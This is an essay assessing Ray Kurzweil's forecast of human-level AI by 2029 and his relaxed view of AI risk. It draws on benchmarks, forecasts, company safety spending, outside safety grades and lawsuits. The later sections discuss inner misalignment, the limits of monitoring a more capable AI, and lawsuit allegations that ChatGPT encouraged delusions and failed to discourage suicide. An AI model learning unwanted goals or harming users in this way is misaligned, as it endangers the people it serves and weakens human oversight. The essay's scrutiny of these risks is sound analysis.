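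AI systems are having more trouble with the lower standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question. Most of the mistakes were visual, such as misreading a picture. The exam is somewhat unfair to AI because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. But "any cognitive task" includes easy ones, and an educated person can still read a picture when someone rewords the question.

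OpenAI's figures on its own research are also mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate across all their work could well be lower. Still, the rate doubled in seven months, and there is plenty of time for it to rise further before the end of 2029.

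Kurzweil told Corbyn that an Oscar-worthy screenplay and deep new philosophical ideas might come later than AI's other abilities. Marcus (2026), a critic, still agrees with him about writing. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* lists Pulitzer-worthy novels and articles among the things that the smartest people can do and machines can't. Marcus offers this as an observation, not a test result, and it would be hard to design a test that everybody accepted.

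Philosophy has the same problem. The Unique Games proof shows that AI can come up with a deep new idea in mathematics, where a computer can check whether the idea works. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when they can reliably mark the answers, but nobody can mark a philosophical idea or a screenplay that way. If Kurzweil turns out to be right about which skills come last, the lack of a reliable way to mark the work is probably the reason.

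### Other forecasts

Forecast dates are only worth comparing if they refer to the same event, and most don't. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new predictions for two different events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Metaculus also has forecasts for two, the arrival of a "weakly general" AI and of a general one, and the medians below date from the second half of 2026. Marcus predicts that AGI won't arrive by 2029.

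| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AI that can do any cognitive task an educated person can | By 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers good enough that a company would rather keep them than the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes a Turing test, a school maths exam and a few other set tasks | September 2027 |
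| Metaculus, general AI | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test and harder exams, and can assemble a model car | November 2030 |
| Marcus | AGI | Not by 2029 |

Lifland and colleagues are much bolder than Kurzweil. They think AI could easily beat the top experts at virtually everything two years before his 2029 deadline for the easier goal of matching an educated person. Their forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

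They changed their minds quickly, though. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds that AI could replace the best human researchers before 2029. They moved mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. After a miss that large, the group should revise the model, but it should also be less sure of the model's next predictions. The group's simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the automated researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

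Others have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

The Metaculus figures complicate Kurzweil's claim that the site's forecast moved to his date of 2029. He was probably citing the easier question, since the forecast he mentions fell as low as 2026, while the forecast for the harder question is still 2030, even years later. If so, the easier question's forecast has since moved back to 2027. The harder question's forecast is a year later than Kurzweil's, but that question includes a robot that can build things, which his definition of AGI doesn't require. Without the robot, its forecast might match his.

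Marcus is the clearest dissenter. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, matched his stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Musk never replied. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, offered to host the bet alongside the Kapor bet.

AI seems closer to meeting some of the terms than others. One task was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. The Unique Games proof came with a computer-verifiable version, so AI must be close to doing this, although "arbitrary" proofs include many from badly written papers. In September 2026, Marcus made the more basic complaint that machines still make things up. He also observed that Musk, who in April 2024 expected AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, now expects AI to do anything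 digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Kurzweil hasn't changed his date in 27 years.

### Kurzweil's track record

Kurzweil often points to his record as a reason to believe him. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and gave himself 86%. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they came true a year or two late. Without the late ones he scores 78%, which would still be excellent for predictions made ten years ahead.

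Other graders have been much harsher. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half to be simply false.

The gap is so wide because many of the predictions describe ordinary life, and a grader has to decide how much of each description must have come true. Kurzweil expected most writing to be dictated by 2009. Good dictation software was on sale by then, so a generous grader could give him some credit, but most people were still typing. A grader who checks only whether the technology existed will score him far higher than one who checks whether people lived as he described.

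The same argument could easily arise over whether AI has reached AGI in 2029. A generous grader might accept a system that proves theorems and holds a convincing conversation, while a strict one might reject it because it still misreads pictures. Kurzweil has used several definitions of AGI, so both could quote him in support. The Kapor bet is less exposed to this dispute because neither man can decide the result alone.

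## His view of AI risk and the record of AI companies

Kurzweil expects AI to match people within a few years, and he is fairly relaxed about it, partly because he believes AI companies put more effort into safety than into new advances. He is almost certainly wrong about that, since the available figures suggest that safety gets only a few per cent of their staff and research computing. He also argues that people will merge with AI, but by his own dates powerful AI will exist for years before they do.

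### What he said about risk

Kurzweil told Corbyn that we have to "monitor what AI is doing" but that "just being against it is not sensible", because its advantages are so profound. PC Gamer also quotes his claim about "all the major companies", which he called "positive".

Two weeks earlier he had given a longer answer on Science Friday, when the host, Ira Flatow, asked how AI could progress without people losing control of it. Kurzweil said AI needed some more guidelines, but many already existed. He said a major company that released something very harmful would face "a lot of liability", so companies were highly motivated to avoid it. He also thought people could imagine new problems more easily than new solutions. The Luddites were right 200 years ago that machines would eliminate their jobs, he said, but nobody then could have named the jobs that replaced them.

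He did worry that someone "not of right mind" could use a lot of intelligence to do harm. He thought fakes were probably the biggest problem AI posed for the 2024 election, because there would be no time to expose a convincing one released just before the vote. His main concern about the approach to the Singularity was speed, since AI is changing work much faster than railways, which took decades to eliminate jobs. None of these worries is about AI escaping human control, which is what Flatow had asked about.

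The book is more alarming than the interviews. If people fail to meet the challenges of the 2030s, Kurzweil writes, "our very survival is in question." He mentions a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines as possible catastrophes, and devotes a chapter, "Peril," to such threats. He is still an optimist in the book, but he takes extinction seriously, which isn't clear from the interviews.

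### The remedies in "Peril"

According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the chapter covers nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. Kurzweil thinks AI could make nuclear command systems less likely to act on a false alarm. He wants laboratories to sequence a new virus's genes in about a day and then quickly design vaccines and treatments. He also proposes an immune system of defensive nanobots, called "blue goo", to fight "gray goo", runaway nanobots that copy themselves. The defensive nanobots would have to be in place around the world before the copying started. The reviewer objects that Kurzweil never considers whether an advanced AI might start a nuclear war itself.

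Kurzweil divides the risks from AI into three kinds. People could misuse an AI that works as intended. Programmers could give an AI instructions that don't match what they want, which he calls outer misalignment. An AI could also learn harmful ways of reaching its goal, which he calls inner misalignment.

One remedy he finds promising is "eliciting latent knowledge", research on getting an AI to tell us everything relevant it knows and not just what it thinks we want to hear. But in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) admits that people won't fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them. Even the best Go player couldn't entirely follow the explanations of a program that played far better. This is a problem for his advice to monitor AI, since monitoring is much less useful when people can't understand what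 they see.

He also thinks the market gives companies strong incentives to make AI beneficial, because they build it to solve people's problems. Above all, he wants people to improve their governments and social institutions.

### The Asilomar guidelines

The guidelines Kurzweil mentioned to Flatow are the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, drafted them. They came out of a 2017 conference on using AI safely, which Kurzweil attended. The organisers were inspired by a 1975 conference where scientists set safety guidelines for recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources).

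Principle 7 says if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Principle 18 says countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and principle 23 says superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation. Kurzweil sees the influence of some principles, including the seventh, in the voluntary commitments that leading technology companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order later that year.

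But the principles aren't binding, and companies and governments haven't consistently followed them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that after a strike in the US war on Iran reportedly killed about 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's AI, though he maintained that a human had made the final decision. Principle 7 would require someone to be able to find out how the AI was used.

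Kurzweil has doubts about banning autonomous weapons, and asks whether we would want our side to obey a ban that the enemy ignored. He also expects military powers to race for superintelligence, and warns that this makes them more likely to neglect safety precautions. He published that warning in the same month he told Corbyn that AI companies were putting safety first.

### How much effort goes into safety

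No company publishes a full account of what it spends on safety. The best figures are partial and date from 2026, two years after Kurzweil made his claim.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. For Kurzweil to have been right that week that companies put more effort into safety than into new advances, new advances would have had to take less than 6%, leaving at least 88% for work that was neither. The estimate covers one week at one company, but Anthropic has the best safety grades in the industry, so its rivals probably don't do much better.

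The staffing figures don't support Kurzweil any better than the computing figures do, though computing could understate the effort if safety research needs more people and fewer chips. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people working on AI safety at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. The count is rough because companies don't like to give numbers. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety, only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+". OpenAI listed eight teams and projects without saying how many people were in them.

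New hiring probably hasn't changed the balance much. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Epoch AI found that sales-related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's. So much of the companies' effort goes into neither safety nor new advances, but that isn't enough to support Kurzweil's claim.

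His best defence is that safety work is hard to separate from other AI development. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots both less harmful and more useful. Counting all such work as safety would raise safety's share, but that share would exceed the one for new advances only if a large part of ordinary AI development counted as safety work.

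The companies have still made some substantial safety efforts. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models. The 20% overhead means that one unit of computing goes to monitoring for every five that do the work. That is a serious expense, though far short of Kurzweil's claim. Anthropic saw no need to pause, but it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

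OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has also promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with protection against AI's risks as a core focus. By comparison, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every nine days.

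### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute also has a panel of seven experts grade the companies' safety practices. A company can have good practices without spending most of its budget on safety, so it could get a good grade even if Kurzweil was wrong about how much effort companies put into safety.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
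|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

The last column covers plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. These grades were already Ds and Fs in the winter edition. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

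The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't neutral, and a different panel might well grade more generously. But some of its findings don't depend on the grading. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their AI approached a danger threshold, and some of them cited competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Kurzweil described this danger in his article but didn't mention it when he reassured Corbyn.

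### Dissent inside the companies

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows that many insiders don't think the companies can manage the pace by themselves, though it doesn't show how the companies divide their budgets.

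In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Newton reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that the post announcing his resignation got 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

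David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The pause in August supports its claim that it slows down. Two resignations can't show what most employees think, but Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss as uninformed, given his job.

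### Does liability keep companies careful?

Kurzweil was right that harmful products would bring lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to minors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes their approach as a template from New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

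OpenAI has done more about these kinds of harm. It told the Future of Life Institute that before releasing a model, it now simulates long conversations to look for problems with self-harm and emotional reliance. It has also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. Fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, though bad publicity would have led it to make the same changes. But if the allegations are true, the threat of liability didn't prevent the harm.

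Liability is an even weaker deterrent against the disasters in Kurzweil's book. No one could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. After a smaller one, a court still couldn't make a company pay more than it has, so a disaster that did ten times more damage than the company could pay for would cost it no more than one that just bankrupted it.

### "Us versus AI"

Kurzweil ended the interview by saying "it is not going to be us versus AI", because AI will go inside us. In the book, AI becomes "an extension of ourselves" when people connect their brains to the cloud.

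By Kurzweil's own dates, merging with AI comes too late to deal with the early risks. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, up to ten years could pass before anyone connects their brain to it and sixteen before the merger is complete. According to the book's jacket, AI will also become superintelligent during the 2030s. For much of this time, people would need other ways to keep a more capable AI safe. If brain–computer interfaces take longer than he expects, the gap will be longer.

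Kurzweil would probably answer that the merger has already started. He told Flatow that nobody goes outside without their phone, and he writes that "we are already a human-machine civilization". He thinks AI will reflect our values because it grows out of our economy, and that "in an important sense it will *be* us".

This view has some merit, since people already rely on AI to think and write, and companies need to sell them something they want. But a phone mostly does what its owner asks, while AI agents can work for hours without anyone directing each step. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research and development computing in that week of July. An AI in a data centre that helps build the next AI doesn't extend anyone's mind the way a phone does. It can also be a product of our economy and still learn goals that nobody wanted, which is the risk Kurzweil calls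 inner misalignment.

Even a completed merger wouldn't remove that risk. Kurzweil expects most of a person's thinking to be nonbiological by the late 2030s, and asks where human decision-making will be then. If the machine part had harmful goals, connecting it to a brain would give it more influence over the person. Engineers would therefore need to make AI safe before people merged with it, along with the nanobots, which are among the dangers in "Peril".

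The merger wouldn't stop people from harming each other. Kurzweil acknowledges that AI will enhance people's intelligence "regardless of our values", so someone who wanted to start a pandemic would become better at it. He proposes distributing AI's powers broadly so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. That might stop a small group from dominating everyone else, but it would also give more people the means to do serious harm.
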